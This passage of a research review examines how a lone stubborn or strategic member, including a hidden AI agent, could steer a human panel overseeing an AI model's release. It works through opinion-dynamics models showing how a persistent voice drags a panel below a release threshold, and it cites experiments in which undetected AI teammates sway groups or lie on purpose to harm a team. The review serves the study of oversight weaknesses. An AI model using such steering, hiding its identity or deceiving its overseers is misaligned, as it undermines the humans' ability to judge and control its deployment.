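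Real people may not reason as the model assumes, so the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory in the 1990s. They secretly chose one of two urns, which held different mixtures of two kinds of ball. Each participant privately saw one ball, which pointed to the correct urn two times out of three, and then publicly guessed the urn. Correct guesses earned money. When the early guesses favoured one urn clearly enough to make it rational to follow them, cascades formed in most rounds, and some were wrong. By the calculation above, one cascade in five should be wrong at that level of accuracy.

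Experience does not seem to remove the problem. The 2021 survey cites a field experiment in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own evidence. It also cites a study of transplant patients who refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

### One random vote on a website

Field experiments show what happens when people don't have to vote, can vote in any order and know little about one another. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news website where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive an up-vote, a down-vote or no added vote. Because the assignment was random, any later difference in ratings between the groups had to come from the added vote, not from the quality of the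 comments.

The false up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised final ratings by 25% on average. Readers did not vote these comments down more often to compensate, but they did correct the false down-votes. According to MIT News, comments with a false down-vote attracted more negative votes than usual, but the increase in positive votes was even larger. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some people followed a negative rating while others corrected it, and that the two reactions cancelled out in the long run.

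The added votes drew attention to comments and increased voting, but the researchers found little evidence that they attracted only readers who were going to vote positively anyway. The same kinds of people voted more favourably, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. Herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, information technology or general news. The sociologist Duncan Watts suggested to MIT News that the contrast between up-votes and down-votes would be easier to explain if the site's users tended to be positive.

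A larger experiment on Reddit only partly reproduced these results. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) took 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, added a single random vote to some of them, and recorded the scores four days later. The figures below compare the average final scores of items with and without an added vote.

| Experiment | After a false up-vote | After a false down-vote |
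|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | 25% higher | No significant change |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | No significant change | 37% lower |

The two websites displayed comments differently, which may explain why down-votes did so much more harm on Reddit. The site in the earlier experiment listed comments by recency. Reddit ranked them by votes and, by default, showed only the top 200 in a discussion. Glenski and Weninger think one down-vote may have been enough to push a new comment out of view in a long discussion. Readers who disagreed with the down-vote would then have had no chance to correct it.

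The averages call for some caution because a few hugely popular items dominate them, while most posts finished with a score of 2 or less. Statistical tests less sensitive to those items showed that false up-votes shifted the scores of comments as well. A false up-vote made a post about 25% more likely to score at least 2,000.

Glenski and Weninger also delayed each vote by a random time of up to an hour. For comments, the effect weakened with delay, and an up-vote added after an hour had no detectable effect. For posts, timing made little difference within that hour, which surprised the researchers. These results fit the cascade model only loosely. An early vote has an advantage when other votes soon follow, but many Reddit posts receive almost no other votes.

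Both experiments compared a false vote with no vote. If a strategic participant would honestly have cast the opposite vote, the effect of their false vote is the difference in average score between items given an up-vote and items given a down-vote. For Reddit posts, that difference is about 16% of the normal average score.

### Popularity and attention

Votes can also affect which options people examine. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), built a website where 14,341 people could listen to and download unknown songs. Some saw only the songs, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each one. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts. All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so differences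 between them showed how much a song's success depended on chance and imitation.

The songs' success became more unequal and less predictable as social influence grew stronger. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could have almost any level of success. If the same is true of oversight, a false early vote will have the most influence when the evidence about a model is ambiguous, which is also when a company is most likely to ask a panel.

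In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), two of the researchers later showed some of 12,207 participants a reversed popularity ranking, in which the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs gradually recovered. The researchers had falsified the whole ranking, which is much more than one participant could normally do. The experiment therefore shows what effect a misleading running total can have, but not how easily somebody could create one.

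*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data from the original music experiment, separating the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it. The download counts influenced which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. On this evidence, a panel whose members must examine every case is safer than a public tool in which participants choose what to look at. Seeing earlier votes could still influence the panel's judgments, as Taylor and his colleagues found with comment ratings.

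### When people estimate a number

Many oversight questions ask for a number, such as the probability that a model will help someone commit a serious crime. Groups often estimate numbers well because individual errors in opposite directions cancel out. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested whether this still holds when people see one another's answers. They asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their estimates after seeing either the average of the others' answers or all of them. According to Giberson's summary in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, the estimates became more alike, but their average did not become more accurate. Participants also grew more confident. Close agreement would look like strong evidence to someone reading a panel's report, even though it came partly from copying.

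Other experiments have found that social influence improves group estimates. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to try to explain the conflict. They found that the result depends on the estimates people make before they interact. If those estimates are spread fairly evenly around the middle, giving a few people more influence tends to make the group less accurate. If most are low and a few are enormous, doing so tends to help, because the enormous estimates would otherwise dominate the average.

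That explanation relies on the researchers' assumption that every member is equally likely to have the extra influence, so the few people with wild estimates rarely get it. A strategic participant would seek that influence to move the estimate in a chosen direction. The benefit found in honest groups is therefore a poor guide to how such a person would affect an oversight panel.

### Where correcting a false signal pays

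People in these crowds had little to gain from undoing someone else's false vote, but traders in a prediction market can make money by doing so. They buy shares that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as the market's estimate of its probability. If a manipulator pushes the price from 50 cents to 55, a trader who still believes the probability is 50% can bet against the event for about 45 cents and expect to get back 50. Economists had largely concluded from this that the effects of manipulation would disappear quickly. In an early test, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them before the race, and their effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

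Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, found much more persistent effects. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a website where traders could at the time turn their winnings into charitable donations. In each market, they chose at random whether to place a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, place one that lowered it by 5 points, or not bet. The bets opened a 10-point gap between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down.

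| Time since the bets | Remaining gap | Share of the original gap undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day figure includes some markets whose event had already been decided. In the remaining markets, traders had closed 41% of the gap.

Rasooly and Rozzi attribute this to traders using the price as evidence. A trader who sees 55% may wonder what other people know and raise her own estimate, so she has less reason to bet against the new price. Farah reasoned the same way about Dana's vote. The researchers suspect that a 5-point change lasted partly because the new price still looked plausible.

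In markets with at least the median number of traders, 33% of the gap closed within a week, compared with 17% in the others. Where Metaculus, a separate forecasting website, had the same question, 47% closed, compared with 23% elsewhere. These comparisons are less certain than the main result because the differences were only marginally significant and the researchers could not randomly assign markets to have more traders or an outside forecast. Still, both patterns fit their theory that more traders bring more money to bet against a false price, and that an outside forecast gives traders a reason to distrust it.

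A follow-up in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars gave similar results. Prices moved back towards their original level but were still distorted after six days. The bets cost an average of about $16 per market, so these markets were small, and the study does not show how well the largest markets would resist manipulation.

### When overseers would correct a false vote

The crowds that corrected false signals best had information that did not come from the crowd. Traders could compare Manifold's price with the forecast on Metaculus, and listeners could hear that the best songs were good. Overseers also have independent evidence when a model fails in a way anyone can check, but they have much less when judging whether a model that has passed its tests would behave well after release. Nobody publishes a reliable independent probability for that, and an overseer's best evidence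 may be what her colleagues seem to think.

Correcting a distortion also takes time. The Manifold traders needed a week to undo a quarter of it, even though they could profit from every correction. A panel that votes aloud in one afternoon has only a few minutes, and members who contradict a colleague may face disapproval rather than earn anything. Hiding the running total until everyone has voted would stop early votes from swaying later ones, but it would also prevent the overseers from learning from honest votes.

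The evidence that early votes have special power is strongest when people act in sequence and each acts only once. More people see an early vote than a later one, there is less evidence to compete with it, and on some websites it also affects what later participants see. Discussion changes these conditions because an overseer who has followed a false vote can hear a good argument and change her mind. But the strategic participant can also speak again and, unlike the others, does not intend to change position.

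## How far can one fixed voice pull a group that keeps revising its views?

In a discussion, overseers can hear the same person many times and revise their views after each round. The statistician Morris DeGroot published the best-known model of this process in 1974. Each person's view is a number, and in every round they replace it with a weighted average of their own view and the views they hear. The weights represent how much they trust each speaker and stay the same throughout. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that everyone in such a group ends up with the same view under mild conditions.

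A stubborn participant influences others but never changes position. Suppose ten overseers discuss a model's risk on a scale from 0 to 10, and the company blocks deployment if the median of their final scores is 7 or more. Nine of them think the risk is 8. The tenth says 3 in every round. The nine give equal weight to all ten views, so the tenth overseer's view has a weight of 0.1, and after one round they stand at

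(0.9 × 8) + (0.1 × 3) = 7.5.

Each later round also removes a tenth of the nine overseers' remaining distance to 3, so 0.9ⁿ of the original distance is left after n rounds. Their scores fall below 7 in the third round. After the fifth, 0.59 of the distance is left, so they have moved 41% of the way, to 5.95. In the model they keep moving toward 3, because every round closes part of the gap and the tenth overseer never moves. Using the median doesn't prevent this, since the nine now sincerely report lower scores.

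An honest overseer who started at 3 would have had the same effect in the first round. But she would also have moved to 7.5 herself, and the discussion would have settled there. Steering therefore lowers the result by about 1.5 points after five rounds, entirely because the strategic participant pretends not to have been influenced by anyone else's view.

*Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proves that everyone ends at the stubborn participant's view if just one other person gives it any weight, provided that the others all influence one another, directly or through intermediaries. Each person's current view can be treated as a mixture of everyone's starting views. Whenever the one listener revises, a little more of the stubborn participant's view enters the mixture, and the others then pick it up from her. The others' starting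 views have no similar way back in, because the stubborn participant listens to nobody. The paper shows that the same result holds when people see only one another's yes-or-no choices, made at random with a probability that matches each person's leaning.

The group can take a long time to move, though. If only one of the nine overseers listened to the tenth, with a weight of 0.1, the group would need about 62 rounds to move halfway. If all nine listened with that weight, the group would pass halfway in the seventh round.

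### Does a larger group help?

Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson used DeGroot's model to work out when a large honest group gets the right answer. Each person starts with a guess that may be wrong but is right on average. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, the shared view approaches the truth as the group grows, as long as nobody has too many connections. Otherwise, the best-connected member's errors carry into the shared view instead of averaging out. Almaatouq and colleagues state the condition in terms of influence, requiring the most influential person's share of the final view to shrink towards zero as the group grows.

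A stubborn participant violates this condition in a group of any size, since her share of the final view is always 100%. But in a group of 1,000 with equal weights, she would need 693 rounds to pull the others halfway to her view. No real meeting lasts that many rounds, so a large group is well protected in practice as long as the weights stay equal.

Influence also matters for participants who lie but are not stubborn. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses groups whose members can misreport their opening views on several channels, such as an online portal and a town-hall meeting, before a platform averages the reports using DeGroot's method. Larger lies carry larger penalties. In equilibrium everybody exaggerates, and the lies cancel out unless the people best placed to manipulate also hold unusual views. On an otherwise honest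 panel, no other lies would offset a lone strategic participant's. In the model, a person's capacity to manipulate also rises with the square of her influence on a channel.

### People who stay tied to their first view

DeGroot's overseers forget where they started. An overseer who began at 8 and now stands at 7.05 treats 7.05 as her view, and nothing draws her back towards the evidence that first led her to say 8. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds that pull:

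new view = h × first view + (1 − h) × weighted average of the views heard

Here h is the weight a person always keeps on her first view. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti mention an interpretation in which each person balances the discomfort of departing from what she privately thinks against the discomfort of disagreeing with the people around her.

Suppose h is 0.5 and the stubborn voice still makes up a tenth of what each overseer hears. Let g be the fraction of the distance towards the stubborn voice that the group has moved when it stops moving. Half of each overseer's view sits at the starting point, where the fraction is 0. The other half is an average of the group, at g, and the stubborn voice, at 1. So

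g = 0.5 × (0.9g + 0.1), which gives g = 0.05 / 0.55 = 0.09.

The group moves about 9% of the way toward the stubborn participant's position, however long that participant talks. The nine overseers settle at 7.55, and the company blocks the model. An honest dissenter who followed the same rule would have left them at 7.75, so the steering effect is only −0.2.

The table shows how quickly the stubborn participant's influence falls as people hold on more firmly to their first views. In every row, that participant has a weight of 0.1 among the views people hear.

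| Weight on first view | Distance moved after five rounds | Distance moved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| None (DeGroot) | 41% | 100% |
| 1% | 40% | 91% |
| 10% | 31% | 47% |
| 25% | 20% | 23% |
| 50% | 9% | 9% |

Much of the disagreement over groups' vulnerability concerns the first column, people's lasting attachment to their first view. Someone who expects a persistent voice to win assumes this attachment is almost zero, and an attachment of only 10% halves the eventual effect. It is hard to tell no attachment from slight attachment in a short experiment, because after five rounds a group with no attachment and a group with a 1% attachment have moved almost equally far.

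*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) observes that people in real communities often keep disagreeing, which the basic DeGroot model has trouble explaining when everyone influences everyone else. It also notes that researchers have proposed many models of social processes but given little attention to validating them experimentally.

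### How much do people actually move?

*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports an experiment with 1,040 people in groups of 40, who answered questions such as how many sweets a jar contained. Each person first gave an estimate alone, then twice saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to and could revise their own. The average weight people gave to their own latest estimate was 0.63 in the first revision and 0.74 in the second, and the share who kept their estimate unchanged rose from 19% to 35%. These figures leave out the 16 to 19% of revisions in which people moved away from the average they saw or went past it.

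With DeGroot's fixed weights, the two numbers should have been equal. The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts a rise, because in the second revision a person's first view is already pulling her back. But people may lose interest in a number they have seen before. If their openness to others kept falling at that rate, a stubborn member of a panel of ten would move the others about 13% of the way toward that member's view and then stall. This estimate deserves little confidence because it extrapolates from two revisions, but it shows that a stubborn member can fail to win over the group even when the others have no permanent attachment to their first views.

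Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, found more openness to others' estimates when they reanalysed an experiment in which Jan Lorenz and colleagues let 144 people revise factual estimates. People gave others' estimates an average weight of 0.53, but some ignored the group completely and others adopted its answer outright.

This variety matters because honest people can be stubborn too. If one of the nine overseers also refused to move from 8, the others would settle midway between the two, at 5.5 instead of 3, even in DeGroot's model. Four honest overseers would have to hold firm at 8 to keep the rest at 7, but they would be just as immovable if the tenth overseer were honest and right.

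In honest groups, firmness is often a sign of knowledge. In the experiment with groups of 40, people whose first estimates were more accurate made smaller revisions, even after the researchers allowed for how far each person stood from the average they saw. Accurate people therefore pulled the group towards themselves without anyone needing to identify them. Madirolas and de Polavieja built a method on the same pattern. When people estimated the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, which is 734 km, the whole crowd's typical answer was 302 km, while those who resisted influence gave about 714 km. A strategic participant can easily fake this signal by refusing to move, so an oversight panel that gave extra weight to whoever moved least would give it to her.

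In all of these models, a lone voice that people hear has some effect from the start. This may not hold for conventions. If labellers are settling on a shared meaning of "harmful", each benefits from using the word as the others do, so one who insists on her own definition may not change anyone else's. Damon Centola and colleagues have studied how large a committed minority must be before everyone else switches. Where such a threshold exists, a strategic participant needs allies or fake accounts to reach it.

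### When people ignore distant views

An extreme position should work well against Friedkin–Johnsen overseers. They move a fixed fraction of the distance towards the stubborn voice, so a voice at 0 pulls them further than a voice at 3. This would not hold if people dismissed views that seemed absurd to them. In the Hegselmann–Krause (bounded confidence) model, each person averages only the views within a certain distance of their own. If overseers listen only to views within 2 points of theirs, a participant who insists on 3 has no effect on nine people at 8, however long she persists.

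Bounded confidence can also split an honest group into camps. Once the gap between two camps is wider than the distance at which people listen, neither influences the other again. *Optimal control of the convergence time in the Hegselmann–Krause dynamics* (Kurz, 2018) adds one strategic agent that can state a different view in each round. That agent can bring the group to a consensus in a finite number of rounds from any set of starting positions.

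The adaptive participant succeeds where the stubborn one fails because people now listen only to views close enough to their own. A fixed position may be too far from the others' views at the start, or may become too far as the group moves. Someone who adjusts can stay close enough to be heard, and can also carry influence between camps that have stopped listening to each other. An honest mediator might do much the same thing to end a deadlock, so the mediator and the strategic participant would be hard to tell apart by what they say.

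The theorem does not limit how many rounds it takes to steer the group, and the model limits how far the group can move in each round. If nine overseers agree and listen only to views within 2 points of their own, one more participant can shift them by at most 2/10, or 0.2 points, per round. Moving them from 8 to below 7 would take at least six rounds, twice as many as the stubborn participant needed in DeGroot's model. Kurz also constructs larger groups in which two large opposing camps barely move for many rounds, whatever a single strategic agent does.

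Finding the best sequence of statements is also hard. *Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) defines the campaign problem, in which one strategic agent tries to get as many people as possible into a target range of opinion by a known date. Even with very few people and ten rounds, only some cases could be solved, and a randomised search almost never found good solutions. As with the voting rules for which useful lies are hard to compute, this is weak protection, because a strategic participant needs only a plan that is good enough. The assumption that everyone takes her statements at face value probably overstates her influence more, because real overseers might become suspicious of a colleague whose opinions kept changing in convenient ways.

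People may not ignore distant views. Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups*, asked 180 people to estimate 32 quantities, including city populations and astronomical figures. After a first estimate, each person saw the average of one or three earlier answers and could revise. Without telling participants, the researchers had mixed in false answers, which made up 0%, 20% or 43% of the sequence. People gave more weight to the figure they saw when it was further from their own, the opposite of what bounded confidence predicts. But most people knew little about these quantities, so they had no strong reason to reject a distant answer. An overseer who has tested a model herself may give distant views less weight.

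Most participants in that experiment either kept their estimate or moved only part of the way to the figure they were shown. False answers often made the groups more accurate. People tend to underestimate large quantities, so a false answer that was too high pulled them closer to the truth, while one that was too low could reinforce their error. Jayles and colleagues conclude that people may resist malicious information better than many assume.

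False answers that pull a group's estimates upwards have still steered the group, even if it ends up nearer the truth. A strategic participant does the most damage when she pushes a panel further in the direction it already errs. Someone who wants a model released, for example, would be most dangerous on a panel that already underestimates its risks. The experiment allowed only one revision per question, so it could not show what a persistent voice achieves over many rounds.

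How organisers display views affects whether people can ignore an outlier. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* reports that people moved substantially more towards an average of other people's estimates than towards a list of the individual estimates. On the panel of ten, a list would show an overseer eight 8s and a 3, and the overseer could dismiss the 3. An average would show only 7.4, which looks reasonable.

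### The person at the centre

In the cases so far, either every overseer has heard the stubborn participant equally, or only one has heard her. The experiment with groups of 40 also tested groups in which one person had far more listeners than anyone else. In half of the groups, everyone had four connections. The other half were star networks, in which one randomly chosen person was connected to the other 39, who saw nobody else's estimates. Participants didn't know which kind of network they were in.

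*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018), a dissertation that includes the experiment, reports that the error of the group's average fell by 10% in the equal networks. In the star networks, the error fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and rose by 19% when it was on the other side. The correlation between how far the central person stood from the group and how far the group then moved was 0.92.

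The central people in this experiment were honest and revised their own estimates, but the average weights give a rough idea of how far someone who never revised could have pulled the group. At the centre of a star network, she would have moved the other 39 people about 53% of the way to her estimate in two revisions, since 1 − (0.63 × 0.74) is 0.53. In an ordinary position with four connections, she would have moved the group less than 2% of the way. *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) calls centralisation the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds, and it matters at least as much for steering.

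Almaatouq and colleagues express centralisation as a number, ω, between 0 and 1:

group estimate = ω × central person's view + (1 − ω) × average of all first views

In a group of 50 with ω at one third, the central person supplies about 35% of the result, compared with 2% when everyone counts equally. A group can be centralised even if everyone is equally connected, because some people talk more, argue better or give way less.

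Free discussion can behave like a star network even when everyone can hear everyone else. When people exchange only numbers, each person contributes one estimate per round. In conversation, one person can speak ten times while another stays silent, and the frequent speaker can give reasons that change how much weight others give her views.

If discussion gives one more or less random member a large influence, that person will pull the group toward the truth more often when most members start on the same side of the group's average as the truth. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2021) tested this in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* with 4,000 people in groups of 20. Half of the groups discussed a question in a text chat for three minutes. The others only exchanged numerical estimates, which they could revise four times. Consistent with this prediction, discussion made the average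 more accurate in 69% of the groups where most members started on the same side as the truth, and in 40% of those where most started on the other side. In groups that exchanged only numbers, the starting positions made little difference.

Groups were also more likely to improve when their most talkative member had started on the right side, although talkative people were hardly more accurate than anyone else. This evidence is limited because nobody assigned people to be talkative, and in a group where most members start on the right side, the most talkative one probably does too. A more direct test checked whether starting positions mattered more in groups where a few people did most of the talking, but it was inconclusive because the sample was too small. Becker and colleagues suspect that status and established relationships would concentrate influence even more in a real organisation than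 among anonymous strangers.

If they are right, a stubborn participant's share of the seats is a poor measure of her influence. If she does 30% of the talking on a panel of ten and the others weigh views accordingly, they move 83% of the way to her position in five rounds of DeGroot's model, instead of 41%. Even if they keep half their weight on their first views, they eventually move 23% of the way instead of 9%, which takes the nine overseers from 8 to 6.85, enough to release the AI model. Talking that much takes a person effort and may annoy the others, but an AI member would not get tired.

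## What happens when an AI agent takes part in a live human group?

An AI agent in a group chat is a language model that reads the other members' messages and writes its own. The agents in this section are ordinary members and do not run the discussion. Researchers only recently began putting such agents in live groups, and most so far had no hidden aim. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how much influence an AI member can have than of steering, which requires a dishonest member.

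### Do people notice?

Overseers who knew which member was an AI could discount its opinions or remove it. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, tested whether people can tell. Groups of three chatted live by text for ten minutes, and each group included zero, one or two AI agents. Everyone had a neutral name such as Kevin or Bob, and nobody told the participants that a teammate might be an AI. The groups ranked items for surviving a winter plane crash, debated whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, or invented a film plot. Afterwards, each participant labelled each teammate "human", "AI" or "not sure".

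The 786 participants made 1,572 of these judgments. They labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, but they also labelled 27.6% of the human teammates as AI. A measure called d' (pronounced "d-prime") compares the two rates:

d' = z(share of AIs called AI) − z(share of humans called AI)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The two positions are −0.476 and −0.595, so the difference is 0.119, or 0.117 after a small statistical correction. A d' of 0 means no ability to tell AIs from humans. Someone who caught 69% of the AIs and wrongly accused 31% of the humans would score about 1. The margin of error around 0.117 runs from −0.007 to 0.257, so the participants may have been guessing.

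Suppose the same rates held on a panel of ten with one hidden AI. An overseer judging her nine colleagues would have a 32% chance of identifying the AI and would wrongly accuse about two of the eight humans. Only about one in eight of her accusations would be correct, hardly better than the one in nine expected from picking colleagues at random. In the experiment, participants who knew more about AI did no better, and performance did not differ reliably by age or education.

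Yan and colleagues trained a statistical model to identify AI agents from features of the messages in the transcripts. In groups with exactly one AI, it picked the right member 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The agents used a more varied vocabulary, a more positive tone and fewer function words such as "the" and "of". Participants were more suspicious of teammates who seemed fast, fluent or scripted, but many humans also seemed that way.

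Software like this would probably do worse on a real panel. The researchers tested it on new groups, but the agents in those groups had the same design as the ones it learned from. An organiser would have no labelled transcripts of an unknown agent and would not know how many agents to look for. The human participants, however, had only text to go on and no warning that an AI might be present. Overseers who expected an AI, or who met on video as they do on Stanford's platform, might be better at spotting one.

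AI agents have already taken part in human groups outside the laboratory. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Moderators and users objected to the undisclosed use of AI and the invented identities.

### What one hidden member changes

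The 2026 study of identity judgments did not measure whether the agents affected the groups' decisions. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), which appears to use the same experiment, reports how agents instructed to be supportive or contrarian affected psychological safety (how safe members feel about speaking up and taking risks) and the discussions themselves. In groups of two people and one contrarian agent, psychological safety was 0.67 standard deviations lower than in all-human groups. Raters who did not know which groups contained an AI scored the discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower. A supportive agent raised the discussion score by 0.59 standard deviations and had no clear effect on psychological safety. These results held whether or not people could identify the AI.

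A drop in psychological safety could matter on an oversight panel, because an overseer who feels uncomfortable speaking may not mention a worrying test result. But the contrarian agent did not make people's answers worse. Participants completed the task alone before and after the discussion, and most comparisons showed no difference in how much they improved. In the survival task, people whose group included one contrarian agent improved by about 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups, even though raters liked those discussions least. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) also found that a hidden contrarian agent lowered psychological safety and satisfaction but hardly changed performance on a creative task.

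These agents had a style of interacting but no goal, so their effects do not amount to steering. In the self-driving car task, for instance, raters graded how well people reasoned, and the paper does not compare which options people chose. A study of steering would have given the agent a preferred option and counted how many people switched to it.

An AI member can also change what people talk about. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) randomly assigned 221 students to discussion threads with or without AI agents and let them return over four days. In the human-only threads, 63% of participants received no reply, compared with 27% or 21% in the threads with AI agents, depending on the type of agent. The students' own comments were also less alike when AI agents were present, which suggests that they raised a wider range of ideas. An honest AI member could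 therefore improve a panel's discussion, but a strategic one would reach just as many people, and those whom everyone else ignored might hear only from the AI.

### Who follows whom?

Whether an AI member pulls a group towards its own views depends partly on how far it adapts to the others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, using a game in which 24 players had to develop a shared description of one abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired the players at random. Each player described the shape in a sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Players earned more money for higher similarity. They knew that some of the others might be AI agents, but not how many.

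The researchers measured consensus by the average similarity of the players' descriptions in the final round.

| AI agents among 24 players | Consensus | Change from all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.75 | 8.0% higher |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.53 | 23.1% lower |
| 12 (50%) | 0.59 | 14.5% lower |
| 18 (75%) | 0.725 | 4% higher |

In the group with three agents, the agents moved further towards the humans' way of describing the shape than the humans moved towards theirs, although the difference was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few agents. In groups with eight or more agents, the humans moved further. The group with 18 agents agreed about as well as the all-human group, but it settled on the agents' way of describing the shape. Players tended to describe the shape as something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, when humans led, but listed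 triangles and squares when agents led. Players in the group with 18 agents also agreed less with the final description than players in the group with three.

The agents all ran on the same language model, so their first descriptions were much more alike than the humans' were, even though the agents did not coordinate. They also changed their descriptions less in the early rounds. A human player who met several of them in a row would have heard much the same description each time, and could easily have taken it for the group's emerging view.

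Chen and colleagues then changed how the eight agents behaved. Agents told to keep their own wording reduced consensus by a further 9.6%, while agents told to imitate their partners left it roughly unchanged. The researchers also calculated the ratio of the agents' influence on the idea behind the final description, such as a rabbit or a set of triangles, to their influence on its wording. It was 0.60 for ordinary agents, 1.30 for persistent ones and 0.34 for adaptable ones. A ratio doesn't show how large either influence was, but the results suggest that persistence gave the agents more say over the idea and made the group less likely to agree.

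Under DeGroot's model, the humans would eventually give in to the persistent agents. They had not done so after forty rounds, possibly because they were less willing to adopt a description when they thought it came from an AI. But if the panel's rules required consensus to act, a strategic participant that wanted to block a decision might need only disagreement.

When a weaker language model filled the same eight seats, consensus recovered to 0.725 because the model could not keep its descriptions consistent from round to round. More capable agents may therefore disrupt a group more, even when they are trying to cooperate.

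The pattern in the table needs more testing. Judging by the number of players, the researchers appear to have run only one group of 24 for each condition, so some of the rise and fall in consensus may be chance. Chance also made the hits differ between groups in Salganik and colleagues' music experiment. The game also rewarded agents for matching their partners and had no correct answer, so the three agents' willingness to follow the humans is weak evidence about how an agent would behave if it were trying to change a safety score.

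### One person facing three agents

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied how people respond when everyone else in a group disagrees with them. A participant sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines matched another line in length. The answer was obvious, but the other members were working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), participants went along with the group on about 32% of those trials. Asch also found that one person giving the wrong answer had little effect, three were enough for nearly the full effect, and one ally who gave the right answer removed most of the pressure to conform.

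Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, replaced the people working for the experimenter with three AI agents. Each of 127 participants stated an opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence in it, then went through four rounds of group chat with the agents, restating both as they went. The participants were randomly assigned to one of three arrangements:

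- All three agents opposed the participant throughout.
- One agent opposed the participant, while the other two offered support.
- One agent opposed the participant at first, and the two supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds.

On questions of fact, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them. The change was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger, depending on the round, than in the group whose supporters switched sides. Opinions changed least and most slowly with a single dissenter. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

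Confidence followed a different pattern, rising quickly under unanimous opposition. By the middle of the experiment, participants who faced it were 0.67 to 0.80 standard deviations more confident than those facing one dissenter. When the supporters switched sides one at a time, confidence rose later but ended 0.77 standard deviations higher than in the single-dissenter group. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when nobody adds information.

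All three agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o, and followed roles that the researchers had assigned, so their agreement was far weaker evidence than agreement among three overseers who had each run their own test. A switch that an experimenter scheduled in advance reflects no private evidence.

When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and became more attached to their original opinion. Others dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously because it seemed independent. Some also became suspicious when an agent changed sides without explanation. The pattern of agreement affected how much people reconsidered, but the comparisons of opinion change counted movement in either direction, so they do not measure how far the agents pulled people to their side.

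The experiment also left out the protection that Asch found most effective, another group member who openly disagrees with the majority. Each participant was the only human in the chat, whereas an overseer on a panel would normally have colleagues who could also voice disagreement with the agents.

### An agent that sets out to do harm

Only one of these experiments used an AI member that was trying to make the group fail. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams, each with three students and an AI assistant, played 25 rounds of trivia. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the AI's answer and discussed the question. Each student then divided influence points among the four team members. The team scored the points it had given to members with the correct answer, so it did best by working out whom to trust.

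The students knew that the assistant was an AI but not that it might turn against them. In the first ten rounds, it was right 75% of the time. In the remaining 15, it gave false answers when it predicted that doing so would harm the team most, taking into account how the students' trust in it would change.

The researchers tried two versions of the attacker. One predicted trust with a neural network trained on students' past behavior, and the other used a simpler psychological theory. Average scores fell under both versions.

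| How the attacker predicted trust | Teams | Chance of so large a fall if the attack had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from data | 13 | Less than 1% |
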